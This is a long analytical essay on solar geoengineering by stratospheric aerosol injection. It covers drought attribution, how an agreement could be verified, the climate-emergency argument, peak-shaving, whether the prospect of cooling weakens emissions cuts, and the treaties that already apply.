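Even if scientists can prove that SAI has changed average rainfall, they can usually only estimate how much it changed the odds of a particular drought, not prove that it caused the drought. Suppose a severe drought used to strike a region in 5% of years, and the chance rises to 10% with SAI in one model. SAI then accounts for half of the risk, and a compensation scheme might charge the operator for half of the loss. If the chance falls to 4% in another model, SAI would have made the drought less likely and the operator would owe nothing.

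The two sides would also have to agree on a baseline. The victim would probably choose the climate before deployment. The operator would choose a world with the same carbon dioxide but no SAI, which would be hotter and might have had worse droughts. Liability rules would have to specify the baseline, because better data cannot settle the choice. A fund could avoid the problem by paying whenever rainfall fell below an agreed level, whatever the cause, but somebody would have to finance it without an admission of fault.

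Accusations would come long before 20 years of rainfall data had been collected. After catastrophic floods in Texas in 2025, conspiracy theorists blamed weather modification. According to the timeline in *Governance and Policy*, the US Environmental Protection Agency responded that July by explaining on its website that the government was not conducting weather modification or geoengineering. Similar accusations between rival states could be far more dangerous.

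Monitoring offers good protection to a government that is not injecting aerosol, because it can refute an accusation if independent instruments find nothing unusual. A government that is injecting has no such defence, since nobody can show that a given flood would have happened anyway. Its neighbours could blame it for almost any disaster, including some caused more by their own neglected dams than by the aerosol. A government focused on the price of aircraft might overlook this risk of deploying alone.

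### Verifying an agreement

States that agreed on a joint programme would need to check that everyone kept to it. *From Particles to Policy*, published in May 2026, suggests basing the agreement on how much energy the aerosol layer reflects, instead of on temperature or rainfall. States would agree on a permitted range and check compliance by measuring the layer. For the manufactured particles discussed in the paper, reflecting each watt per square metre requires about 7 million tonnes aloft. If a programme had a limit of 0.7 watts per square metre, or about 5 million tonnes, a measurement accurate to 5% could miss an excess of roughly 250,000 tonnes.

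The paper's second idea is to put identifying marks in the particles. Manufacturers would add trace amounts of elements or isotopes in a different combination for each batch. Twenty markers, each at one of ten levels, would allow 10²⁰ combinations, far more than any programme would need. A hidden factory signature would guard against copying. Inspectors could then collect particles from the stratosphere and work out who had injected more than their share.

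The marks would be hard to read. A sample would contain particles from many batches, and measuring it in bulk would blur their codes together, so laboratories would have to examine individual particles about half a thousandth of a millimetre across. More importantly, the marks would identify only states that used them. The stratosphere already contains unmarked sulphate, so the lack of a tag would not expose a rogue state that injected sulphur dioxide. The paper accepts that a small covert release would narrow the list of suspects without identifying the culprit.

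Its authors also have a commercial interest in the answer. Roby Yahav, Amyad Spector and Doron Kushnir work at Stardust Labs in Israel, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, consults for Stardust on international law and ethics. Spector co-founded Stardust Solutions, which is developing reflective particles and has raised $60 million on top of an earlier $15 million, according to Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. A treaty requiring traceable particles would rule out sulphur dioxide, the cheap alternative to the company's product.

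The same four took the argument to the law and security website Lawfare that December. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) presents engineered particles as a way to build the measurement tools that any decision would need. That overstates how much depends on the particles, because only the tagging requires something like Stardust's product. Satellites measured Pinatubo's sulphate well, and an agreement could set limits on a sulphate layer in the same way, although droplet size would be harder to control.

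The paper calls deployment premature and proposes starting with minuscule releases, followed by trials in which two or three states try to recover and identify each other's particles. In a later exercise, one participant would break the agreed limit by an amount announced in advance, to test whether the others could detect it. The first steps would need no treaty. For anyone who thinks outdoor research builds momentum towards deployment, this is a reason to oppose the plan, even if the measurements are useful.

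There is some historical evidence that states cooperate more easily when they can check on one another. The Montreal Protocol limited the production and consumption of particular chemicals, so compliance depended on quantities governments could count rather than on the thickness of the ozone layer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests and send their data to every signatory. But the treaty has never entered into force, because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

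Clear measurements could also make an agreement less fair. Under the paper's scheme, a state that blamed a drought on another member's excessive injections would first have to show that the member had exceeded its limit. If it had not, the claim would fail even if the drought was real. This would stop many invented grievances, but a country would have no remedy under those rules if a programme that stayed within its limits weakened the country's monsoon.

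## The argument from climate emergency

A government that deployed SAI over its neighbours' objections would probably claim that it had no time left to persuade them. Its argument would go something like this:

1. Climate change is causing a catastrophe, or is about to.
2. Cutting emissions would take too long to prevent it.
3. SAI would cool the planet quickly enough to prevent the catastrophe, or at least make it much less severe.
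4. SAI would do less harm than the catastrophe.
5. So governments should use SAI.

In a more cautious version of the argument, the conclusion is only that governments should have SAI ready in case the first four statements ever become true. People can accept that version without believing there is an emergency now.

### The case for being ready

The most careful statement of the cautious version is *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, which Jason Blackstock, David Keith and eight other scientists wrote after a week-long study. They define a climate emergency as severe consequences that arrive too fast for even immediate emissions cuts to prevent much of the harm. This builds the second premise into the definition, but the premise is sound for carbon dioxide. Aggressive cuts would take several decades to stabilise its concentration and start lowering it, and removing the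 gas from the air would be about as slow. Methane is a partial exception because it lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere.

Blackstock and colleagues judged the chance of a climate emergency too large to neglect, though they did not estimate it. They distinguished emergencies that people can see coming from those that have already begun. If Greenland's ice started to decay fast enough to threaten coasts within several decades, there would still be time to test SAI and compare methods. If heat waves or droughts were already doing great harm, governments would want to act sooner. The amount of cooling needed would also depend on the emergency. Protecting mountain snow might only require offsetting further warming, whereas saving Greenland's ice might require cooling the world below its pre-industrial temperature. The group did not recommend deployment, which it thought extraordinarily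 risky in the near term, and took no position on whether the research should go ahead.

Later work on tipping points has strengthened the first premise. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in part of the climate system sustains itself. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) puts the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet between 0.8 and 3.0°C of warming. Warming has already passed the lower end of that range, so the ice sheet may have crossed its threshold. SRM360's *SRM & the AMOC* (2026) warns that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat north from the equator, could collapse this century, with devastating effects around the world.

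The prospect of overshoot adds to the case. Many plans for limiting warming to 1.5°C now allow the temperature to exceed that level until carbon dioxide removal brings it back down. The planet might then spend decades above several thresholds, and SAI is the only known method that could plausibly hold the temperature down in the meantime.

Some people reject the first premise. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that the consequences of climate change for human societies have so far been marginal, and that public debate wrongly treats them as already catastrophic. This is a reason to doubt that there is an emergency today, but much less of a reason to doubt that there would be one at 2 or 3°C above pre-industrial levels.

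### Seeing a tipping point in time

Breakthrough Journal also objects that keeping SAI for an emergency presumes a clear threshold that people could observe. Scientists do have a method for spotting some tipping points in advance. A system usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches one. If it recovers at a rate λ per year, a share e^(−λ) of any disturbance remains after one year. When λ is 1, 37% remains. If λ falls to 0.2, 82% remains, and the system's natural fluctuations have five times the variance. At the tipping point, λ reaches zero and disturbances no longer fade.

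To measure λ, researchers have to watch the system recover many times. If an ocean current takes 20 years to recover, a century of measurements covers only about five recoveries. Continuous direct measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004. The method also assumes that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015) point out in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate* that rapid warming breaks this assumption for ice sheets, ocean circulation and large forests, so these systems may give no reliable warning. Timothy Lenton had led the 2008 study that identified many of the tipping points people now worry about.

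The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) shows how hard it would be to agree on a warning. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) gives one in its title. But according to the title of a 2025 paper by McNamara, cited in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a slowed response is not a robust signal of collapse. A government that wanted to deploy could cite the first paper, and its opponents could cite McNamara's.

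The warning would also have to come early, because SAI acts within a year or so only if the aircraft already exist. Developing them takes a long time, so a government that waited for a clear signal before starting would lose much of the speed that made SAI attractive. This supports preparing in advance, but it also means that an unprepared state could not use SAI as a rapid response.

### Cooling after the threshold

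Many tipping elements do not automatically reverse when the temperature comes back down. As Greenland's ice melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air. Air is roughly 6°C warmer for each kilometre lower, so a surface that had dropped 300 metres would be in air nearly 2°C warmer. Returning the climate to the temperature at which the melting began might therefore not stop it. Sillmann and colleagues conclude that operators would probably have to over-cool the planet to restore a slow element such as an ice sheet, and that even this might fail.

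The case for SAI is weaker in West Antarctica. Much of the ice there rests on rock below sea level, where warm ocean water can reach it. Blackstock and colleagues doubted that cooling could stop such an ice sheet once it began to slide into the sea. In *Climate engineering reconsidered*, Barrett, Lenton and colleagues later estimated that SAI would take centuries to reverse the process. Barrett's group thought SAI could probably slow the melting of Greenland, but that countries might do better to adapt to the gradual rise in sea level.

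The ocean also responds slowly to late cooling. *Flawed Emergency Intervention* (Pflüger, 2024) compared two simulated programmes that both aimed for 1.5°C of warming while carbon emissions stayed high. One began gradually in 2020 and kept ocean temperatures and currents roughly as they are today. The other began abruptly in 2080. It brought the surface and the top 100 metres of the ocean back to 1.5°C in about ten years, but the deep ocean stayed warm. The AMOC remained weaker, and the sinking of cold water in the North Atlantic, which had collapsed, only partly recovered. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni told ECO Magazine that SAI might slow or prevent tipping (*Emergency Atmospheric Geoengineering Wouldn’t Save the Oceans*). SAI therefore looks more useful for preventing such changes than for reversing them. No programme began in 2020, and one that started in the 2030s or 2040s would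 probably have results between the two.

Even early SAI might not protect the AMOC if operators injected at the wrong latitude. Climate models had disagreed about whether SAI would prevent the circulation from weakening. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection could prevent future Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation decline* (Bednarz, Goddard and colleagues, 2024) uses a single model to show that the answer depends heavily on the latitude of injection, so differences between models are not the only cause of the disagreement. *Response of Tipping Elements to Different Strategies of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* finds a similar difficulty across several tipping elements, including ice sheets and rainforests. The strategy that best reduces the risk of tipping may not produce the best pattern of temperatures. That study measures climate conditions that indicate a risk of tipping, which is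 weaker evidence than simulating whether SAI prevents a collapse.

Reflective reports a lack of modelling on how SAI would affect the subpolar gyre, a rotating system of currents in the North Atlantic that could tip separately from the AMOC. SRM360 thinks SAI could help reduce the risk of an AMOC collapse, but it also sees large uncertainties and new risks.

Sillmann and colleagues also raise a weaker objection, that operators would have to choose the dose with the same climate models that had failed to predict the emergency. If those models underestimated how strongly the climate responds, the dose of SAI would be too high. But operators could start with a smaller dose and adjust it as they measured the temperature. And a model that failed to predict the collapse of an ice sheet could still predict temperature well.

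Lethal heat fits the emergency argument better than most tipping points because it kills people immediately, and cooling would reduce it without rebuilding an ice sheet or restarting a current. Sillmann and her co-authors doubted in 2015 that SAI would make extreme weather less common, but a decade later the Royal Society was more optimistic, at least about a well-coordinated programme. Monsoon failure fits the argument much less well because SAI could make it worse.

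### Who may declare an emergency

Even with perfect forecasts, people could disagree about when a danger had become an emergency. Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, identifies three elements of an emergency, all open to dispute: a high risk of serious loss, a need to act quickly, and a belief that the proposed response is necessary. Sillmann and colleagues, who include Horton, write that an emergency is "declared" rather than "discovered", and that politicians or the media could trigger one for their own purposes. They liken the use of SAI against a future emergency to pre-emptive war.

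Horton worries that governments will abuse emergency powers. The Roman Republic appointed temporary dictators to deal with extraordinary threats, and the office eventually helped to destroy the Republic. India's government used the emergency of 1975 to 1977 to suspend civil and political rights. Horton accepts that institutions can limit such abuses. One common limit is an expiry date, but a large SAI programme could not safely end on a fixed date because of termination shock, so it might have to continue long after the emergency that justified it.

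He also relied on a 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which found no tipping point that was likely, highly damaging and abrupt. Newer evidence makes some tipping points look more likely, but Greenland's ice would still take centuries to disappear. Horton recommended dropping the emergency argument from debates about climate policy. The argument has survived in the press. *If geoengineering is ever deployed in a climate emergency, transparency is key* (QOSHE, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that some people see SAI as an emergency brake.

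Somebody has to declare an emergency, but the declaration need not be arbitrary. The World Health Organization declares health emergencies under agreed rules, after consulting a committee of experts. Governments could agree in advance on what would justify SAI and who would decide. But no treaty authorizes anyone to declare a climate emergency for the whole world. If every state may judge for itself, the most alarmed one decides, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. An emergency also gives that state a reason to skip sharing evidence and holding a vote, which are remedies for the curse but take time.

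Private actors have used the same reasoning. Luke Iseman, who founded Make Sunsets, a start-up that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, told Miller in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that he was acting in an emergency and that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". He added that nobody had asked him whether he wanted runaway climate change. That is a fair complaint against large emitters, but it gives him no authority over the other people they didn't ask. His releases also fail Horton's test of necessity because they are far too small to avert any emergency. A country facing lethal heat would have a much better claim, since SAI might save its people, but its neighbours would still have to live with the effects.

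### Arming the future

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner questions even the cautious version in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), where he reconstructs it as an argument for research. In this version, emissions cuts are the best policy but are not happening. If that continues, people some decades from now may have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Both would be bad, but geoengineering would be less bad. They could not choose it unless research started soon, so research should start soon.

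His first objection is that research might make the emergency more likely by weakening efforts to cut emissions. How much this matters depends on how well SAI would work. If the emergency would cause harm D without SAI and G with it, and research raises its probability from p to q, then research reduces expected harm only if qG is less than pD. If SAI would halve the harm, research reduces expected harm as long as it less than doubles the chance of an emergency. If SAI would remove only a tenth of the harm, a rise from 10% to just over 11% cancels the benefit. Pflüger's results therefore weaken the case for research aimed only at a late rescue. The calculation leaves out the cost of research and the chance that someone deploys SAI without an emergency.

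Gardiner also thinks the argument ignores other ways to help. Governments could fund a crash programme for cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels for rapid use, or set up an international programme for climate refugees. They could do these things and still fund research, so this objection works only against people who want research instead of these measures. Gardiner replies that anyone who thinks all the better policies are politically impossible should explain why research alone would succeed. One answer is that research costs far less than the alternatives and does not require an international agreement.

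Gardiner's strongest point is that talk of what "we" may have to choose hides who is responsible. One generation would cause the emergency and another would have to deal with it. Someone who puts others in danger through a moral failure owes them more than a risky way out. He suggests that people alive now might owe future generations a large compensation fund, or might even have to try risky geoengineering on themselves first. This argument adds to what the present generation owes, but it does not show that research is wrong.

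Gardiner then questions whether choosing the lesser evil is always right. Some people would refuse to kill an innocent grandmother even to prevent a greater evil, and their refusal does not seem irrational. Others would act but think the act had stained their lives. Gardiner calls this a "marring evil" and illustrates it with William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which the Nazis make a mother choose which of her two children will live. A government that used SAI might save more people than it harmed, but it could harm people whom the warming would have spared.

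Svoboda, in *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument*, replies that treating a climate emergency as this kind of dilemma requires the controversial claim that sometimes every option is wrong. It may also leave a government with no guidance about what to do. A less demanding idea is agent-regret, the kind of regret a blameless driver feels after hitting a child. A government could feel this regret and compensate the victims while still believing it had chosen correctly. If the choice really were forced, refusing to use SAI would also leave people to die.

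Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, analysed the structure of the argument to see which objections undermine it. Gardiner's doubts about marring evils mainly concern deployment. The case for research is more vulnerable to the factual objections, especially the possibility that late deployment would not work.

### Shaving the peak instead

Horton prefers to base the case for SAI on peak-shaving, in which a small dose would rise slowly to a modest level, then shrink as greenhouse gas concentrations fell. Nobody would have to predict a tipping point or declare an emergency, and a gradual start would give scientists time to notice harm before stopping became dangerous.

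The size of the programme would depend almost entirely on emissions. The Royal Society estimates that if emissions cuts limited peak warming to 2.0°C, holding it at 1.5°C would take 4 to 8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at the programme's peak. Under present policies, which are projected to lead to 3.1°C of warming, it would take 13 to 26 million tonnes, or more because each additional tonne would cool less than the last.

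Ending the programme would be harder than starting it. By the IPCC's best estimate, each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so lowering the underlying warming from 2.0 to 1.5°C would mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes. At a net removal rate of 10 billion tonnes a year, roughly a quarter of current human emissions, this would take about 110 years. The choice of injection latitude could matter even after that, because in some simulations SAI changes the AMOC in ways that affect northern temperatures for centuries after the injections stop.

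Barrett and colleagues find peak-shaving no more convincing than the emergency argument. SAI would not remove the incentive to free ride on other countries' emissions cuts. They also argue that SAI would be most effective before a tipping point, when many countries would see no need to take the risk. After a disaster, governments might agree to use it, but it might be too late. Clean energy has become much cheaper since they wrote, which makes deep emissions cuts more plausible, but present policies still fall far short of what peak-shaving would need.

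Barrett and his co-authors worry more about a programme that never ends than about a sudden stop. Countries might adapt to a world with more carbon dioxide and less sunlight instead of phasing SAI out. They might add lime to the sea to protect corals, and engineer fish for warmer water and crops for dimmer, more diffuse light.

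## Whether the prospect of cooling weakens emissions cuts

Peak-shaving works only if governments keep cutting emissions while SAI masks the warming that motivates the cuts. Many opponents expect governments to cut less, and some think even research on SAI would have this effect. This worry is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. A homeowner with fire insurance may take less care to prevent a fire because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. The comparison is loose, since nobody would compensate the world if SAI failed. Wagner (2021), in *Geoengineering*, notes that the concern is broader than moral hazard, because people worry about any rise in emissions that the prospect of cooling might cause. "Mitigation deterrence" is a better name for it.

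The prospect of cooling could weaken emissions cuts in several ways. People who hear about SAI might worry less about warming, and so fly more or stop supporting a carbon tax. Governments might substitute cheap cooling for expensive emissions cuts. Fossil fuel companies might promote the idea to delay regulation, whether or not they expect it to work. Planners might build future cooling into their targets and then find that nobody can supply it.

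Researchers can test the effect on individuals by telling a randomly chosen group about SAI and comparing their behavior with that of people who weren't told. Showing that a government had substituted SAI for emissions cuts would require evidence of a weakened target or tax, and documents giving SAI as the reason. Lobbying records and internal papers could reveal whether companies were using SAI to delay regulation. Published climate plans would show whether officials were counting on cooling that no one had arranged. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns individuals in surveys and laboratories. The objection is mostly about governments and companies, for which there is mainly theory.

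### A carbon tax that firms do not believe in

Acemoglu and Rafey (2023), in *Mirage on the horizon*, show how SAI could do harm even if it worked perfectly, had no side effects, and belonged to a government that wanted only the best for its people. Their simplest model has three steps:

1. Energy firms decide whether to pay a fixed cost to switch to clean technology.
2. The government sets a carbon tax.
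3. Firms decide how much to produce.

The government sets the tax after firms have invested, so the tax can no longer encourage them to switch. The best tax at that point equals the damage from one more tonne of carbon. The government might like to promise a higher tax in advance, but firms know it would have no reason to keep the promise.

If all firms are alike, the economy settles at the one tax at which switching breaks even. If more firms switched, there would be less carbon in the air, so the government would set a lower tax and switching would lose money. If fewer switched, the tax would be higher and switching would be profitable.

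Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) makes each tonne of carbon less harmful, so firms expect a lower carbon tax and fewer of them switch to cleaner technology. Carbon then builds up until an extra tonne does as much damage as it did before SAI, which brings the tax back to its old level.

Suppose firms switch at a carbon tax of $50, and the tax equals the damage done by one more unit of carbon. If S units do S²/2 dollars of damage, one more unit does about S dollars. Without SAI, carbon settles at 50 units and does $1,250 of damage. Now suppose SAI removes a fifth of the damage at every level of carbon. The tax at 50 units would be only $40, so fewer firms switch, and carbon rises to 62.5 units, where the tax is $50 again. Total damage is now about $1,560, a quarter more than without SAI. If damage rose more steeply with carbon, a smaller increase in carbon would bring the tax back to $50,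 and total damage could fall.

When SAI discourages firms from switching to clean technology, climate damage rises but firms save the cost of switching, so society is not necessarily worse off. Society loses in the model because firms invest too little in clean technology even without SAI. New competitors sometimes replace existing firms and inherit their clean technology for free, and firms ignore this benefit when they decide whether to switch. SAI therefore discourages investments that are worth more to society than to the firms making them.

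Acemoglu and Rafey fitted a longer-running version of the model to 2016 data on world energy use. In this version, SAI that removed 10% of climate damage reduced clean investment by 78.8%, raised emissions by 14.8% and lowered welfare by 0.113%, or about $84 billion a year. If the government could have committed to future taxes that kept clean investment constant, the same SAI would have raised welfare by 0.066%.

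The modelled fall in investment is probably too large. Firms in the model are identical, so a slightly lower expected tax makes switching to clean technology unprofitable for all of them at once. Acemoglu and Rafey show that if firms' costs differ widely, SAI discourages far fewer of them. In the calibration, the whole world also charges the right carbon tax, about $73 per tonne of carbon or $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and avoiding that tax is the only reason to adopt clean technology. In reality, many emitters pay no carbon price that SAI could undermine, and some choose wind and solar because they are cheap. In a column for The Jordan Times, Acemoglu stresses how much more cost-effective wind and solar have become.

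The model is also an awkward argument against SAI in particular, because anything else that reduces the damage from each tonne of carbon would lower the tax in the same way. Flood defences would do this, as would another country's emissions cuts, and few people would oppose flood defences on these grounds. The model makes a better case for solving the problem of broken promises, for example with a minimum price in carbon markets or subsidies paid when firms invest. If a government could subsidise clean technology without waste, SAI would raise welfare.

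Governments do break such promises. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, and Spain went back on its solar subsidies after production costs fell unexpectedly. Acemoglu and Rafey also cite the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which Congress created in 1990. Cheaper transport for low-sulphur coal lowered the price of permits, and power companies adopted only a third as much cleaning equipment as the government had aimed for. This supports the claim that a cheap substitute can discourage clean investment. But low-sulphur coal reduced sulphur emissions, whereas SAI would leave the carbon dioxide in the air.

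The worst outcome in the model comes when everyone is confident that SAI will arrive but it does not. By then firms have cut their clean investment, and there is no SAI to mask the extra warming. Planners who counted on SAI when setting targets would run the same risk.

### Cutting emissions out of fear

Acemoglu and Rafey assume that SAI is harmless and that one government controls it. If a rival might deploy it and do harm, the prospect of SAI becomes a reason to cut emissions, as in Millard-Ball's model of a rogue nation. The two theories are compatible, since the prospect of SAI should weaken emissions cuts if governments expect it to help them and strengthen cuts if they see it as a threat.

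In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry, Kroll and colleagues tested whether the prospect of cooling weakens emissions cuts, using 120 students at Appalachian State University in North Carolina. In each round, each member of a three-person group started with 100 units of money and could spend some to protect the whole group from a disaster. In the first five rounds, this was their only option, and they spent about 48 units on average. In the next ten, some groups could also use SAI if they had bought too little protection. SAI was free but could not prevent all the losses. The highest level any member chose applied to all three, although they wanted different amounts.

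Students without the SAI option spent an average of 32.6 in those ten rounds, and students with it spent 41.0, about a quarter more. Both averages were lower than in the first five rounds, so the option slowed the usual decline in cooperation but did not reverse it.

SAI always worked as expected in that game. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, tested a version in which it could fail. They put 104 people in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. A group that contributed 100 tokens avoided the disaster completely, and one that contributed less lost a share of what its members had kept. In some sessions, any member of a group that fell short could deploy SAI for free. Everyone kept their remaining tokens if it worked and lost them all if it failed. The players knew the odds before they contributed.

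| | No SAI | 10% chance that SAI works | 30% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted group contribution, with equal starting tokens | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual group contribution | 77.9 | 95.0 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 65.4 |
| Groups that avoided the disaster by contributing | 7.7% | 38.9% | 33.3% | 36.1% | 8.3% |
| Players who deployed SAI when they could | – | 6.8% | 3.1% | 15.3% | 79.5% |

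The theory assumed that players cared only about their average winnings, and it predicted that SAI would either make no difference to contributions or end them. Instead, contributions rose by about a fifth when SAI had a 50% or lower chance of working. Cherry and his co-authors suggest that players feared somebody else would deploy it. The fear was reasonable, because even when SAI had a 10% chance of working, 6.8% of players used it. At that rate, the chance that at least one member of a group of four will use it is roughly one in four.

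When SAI had a 90% chance of working, contributions fell by about a sixth. This drop is based on only 36 group decisions and could be due to chance, but both theories would predict a fall. Supporters of research hope to make SAI safer and better understood. If they succeeded, people would have less reason to fear it and the extra effort seen in these games might disappear, so the results are more reassuring about SAI as people see it now than about SAI after successful research.

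### What people do after reading about SAI

Other experiments leave out the strategy and just tell people that SAI exists. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015) gave 658 Germans €10 each, which they could keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 per 50 kg of carbon dioxide. Before deciding, one group read a basic text about climate change, another read the same text with a section on SAI, and a third read a longer text about climate change, in case the amount of reading mattered.

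People who read about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) bought an average of 4.59 offsets, compared with 4.00 among those who read the basic text and 4.22 among those who read the longer one. These differences were not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education, attitudes and other factors, Merk and colleagues found that reading about SAI significantly raised purchases, by about 0.8 offsets.

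The evidence against a large decrease in offsets is stronger than the evidence for an increase. Some of the adjustments used attitudes, such as how morally obliged people felt to help, that the survey measured after people read the text. Reading about SAI could have changed those attitudes, so the adjusted figure is hard to interpret. The unadjusted averages are more useful, and they are consistent with anything from about 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more, compared with the basic text.

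Merk and colleagues think people bought offsets to make SAI less likely. But purchases rose both among people who opposed even laboratory research or were unsure about it and among those who had no objection to it. Alarm about climate change does not explain the increase either, since people who said that SAI had not made them more alarmed also bought more.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans and published their analysis plan in advance. They hid the study's purpose by mixing climate change with topics such as abortion and gene editing. One group read about SAI, one about cutting emissions, and one about racism. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence of their earnings to charity and click on links to petitions.

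| | Read about SAI | Read about cutting emissions | Read nothing about climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax, out of 5 | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions, out of 5 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

None of the planned comparisons showed a significant effect. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo conclude that any effect on the share of people donating must be smaller than 5 percentage points. Only about 15% of people gave to the climate charity, so a drop of almost 5 points would still mean losing nearly a third of the donors.

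In an unplanned comparison, people who read about SAI were significantly less inclined to reduce their own emissions than people who read about cutting emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo do not count this as moral hazard, because the SAI group was about as inclined to do so as people who had read nothing about climate. The difference would still matter if news about SAI replaced news about cutting emissions, because readers would then miss the encouragement to reduce their own.

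Earlier studies had mixed results, according to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's review. In 2016, Fairbrother found no effect on people's willingness to pay taxes. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emissions cuts, and that the size of the reduction depended on how the text described geoengineering. Another study by Cherry's group found in 2021 that information about SAI increased support for a carbon tax. These results make a large effect on ordinary people unlikely, but a small effect in either direction remains possible.

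*Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, published by Andrews, Delton and Kline in 2022, describes an experiment that came closer to policy-making. Some players were "citizens" trying to prevent a climate disaster, and others were "policymakers". SAI could fail in this game but could not do any harm. Citizens did not contribute less because SAI was available, but policymakers expected, to some extent, that they would. Officials who wrongly expect the public to relax its efforts could therefore make poor decisions that undermine mitigation.

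### Governments and the historical record

Critics of SAI have good reason to be unconvinced by evidence from offsets and petitions. A finance minister who wants to avoid an unpopular tax has different motives from a student in a game, and can find SAI useful without believing in it. In his Jordan Times column, Acemoglu says doubts about wind and solar will appeal to politicians who do not want to disrupt coal communities. Acemoglu and Rafey's model also predicts worse outcomes when the government gives too little weight to climate damage, as it might under pressure from lobbyists. Fossil fuel companies have a motive to apply that pressure, since the prospect of SAI already raises their value in Hartzmark and Shue's model.

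Geoengineering has been proposed in place of emissions cuts before. When Lyndon Johnson's advisers raised the idea of reflective particles in 1965, they did not propose burning less fossil fuel. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed a bill to cap American emissions and presented geoengineering as a cheaper alternative. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, a 2020 paper by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, describes a longer pattern that is the closest historical parallel to planners counting on cooling that never comes. Since the 1990s, governments and modellers have repeatedly relied on technologies such as carbon capture, and later large-scale carbon removal, which then fell far short of expectations.

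The record is much weaker evidence that SAI has caused anyone to cut emissions less. Gingrich would very probably have opposed the bill anyway, and it failed mainly because senators worried about its cost. There is no well-documented case of a government weakening a climate target because it expected SAI. That is only slightly reassuring, since SAI has never been available. The temptation to weaken targets would be much greater once a programme had visibly stopped temperatures from rising.

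### The cost of avoiding the subject

Advocates of research reply that global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a third while the subject was taboo, from the 1990s until 2006, and that politicians who wanted to delay cuts had plenty of other excuses. Avoiding the subject also leaves governments with poorer estimates, which worsens the unilateralist's curse. It could even weaken the case for emissions cuts, if research would have shown that SAI was more dangerous than people hoped.

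Those who doubt that the prospect of cooling weakens emissions cuts can also point to adaptation. Some environmentalists once feared that preparing for climate change would weaken efforts to prevent it, and Al Gore called adaptation a kind of laziness in 1992. It is now a normal part of climate policy. The parallel is imperfect, because solar geoengineering could change the weather in other countries and a sea wall does not, but it suggests that people can take another response to climate change seriously without abandoning emissions cuts.

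The harm from deterrence depends on how much it raises emissions. Suppose people emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for 30 years, and the prospect of SAI raises this by the 14.8% in Acemoglu and Rafey's calibration. By the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C per trillion tonnes, the extra 180 billion tonnes would cause about 0.08°C of warming. A well-run SAI programme could easily mask that, but would have to keep doing so for centuries unless somebody removed the extra carbon dioxide.

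The danger is greater if SAI persuades governments to abandon deep cuts. If emissions fell steadily from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, they would total 600 billion tonnes, compared with 1,200 billion if they stayed level. The extra emissions would add about 0.27°C of warming by the end of the 30 years, and almost 0.2°C more with each further decade at that level.

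## What existing law forbids and permits

Suppose one of the ten capable states, wanting only to cool the planet, starts injecting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere above its own territory without consulting anyone. It controls its own airspace, so the flights need no foreign permission. But the gas will spread beyond its borders, and other rules might make the injections unlawful. No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering, so lawyers have to apply rules written for weapons, refrigerants, acid rain and waste dumping.

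| Rule | Capable states outside it | What triggers it | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), 1977 | France | Military or other hostile use | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None | Harm through changes to the ozone layer; trade in or production of listed chemicals | Conciliation; under the protocol, possible loss of trading rights |
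| Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, 1979 | China, Japan, India, Brazil | Air pollution that crosses borders | Review by a committee |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1982 | United States | Pollution of the sea, including through the air | Binding ruling by a court or tribunal |
| London Protocol, 1996 | United States, Russia, India, Brazil | Dumping at sea | Review by a compliance group; arbitration |
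| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | United States | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | No penalty |
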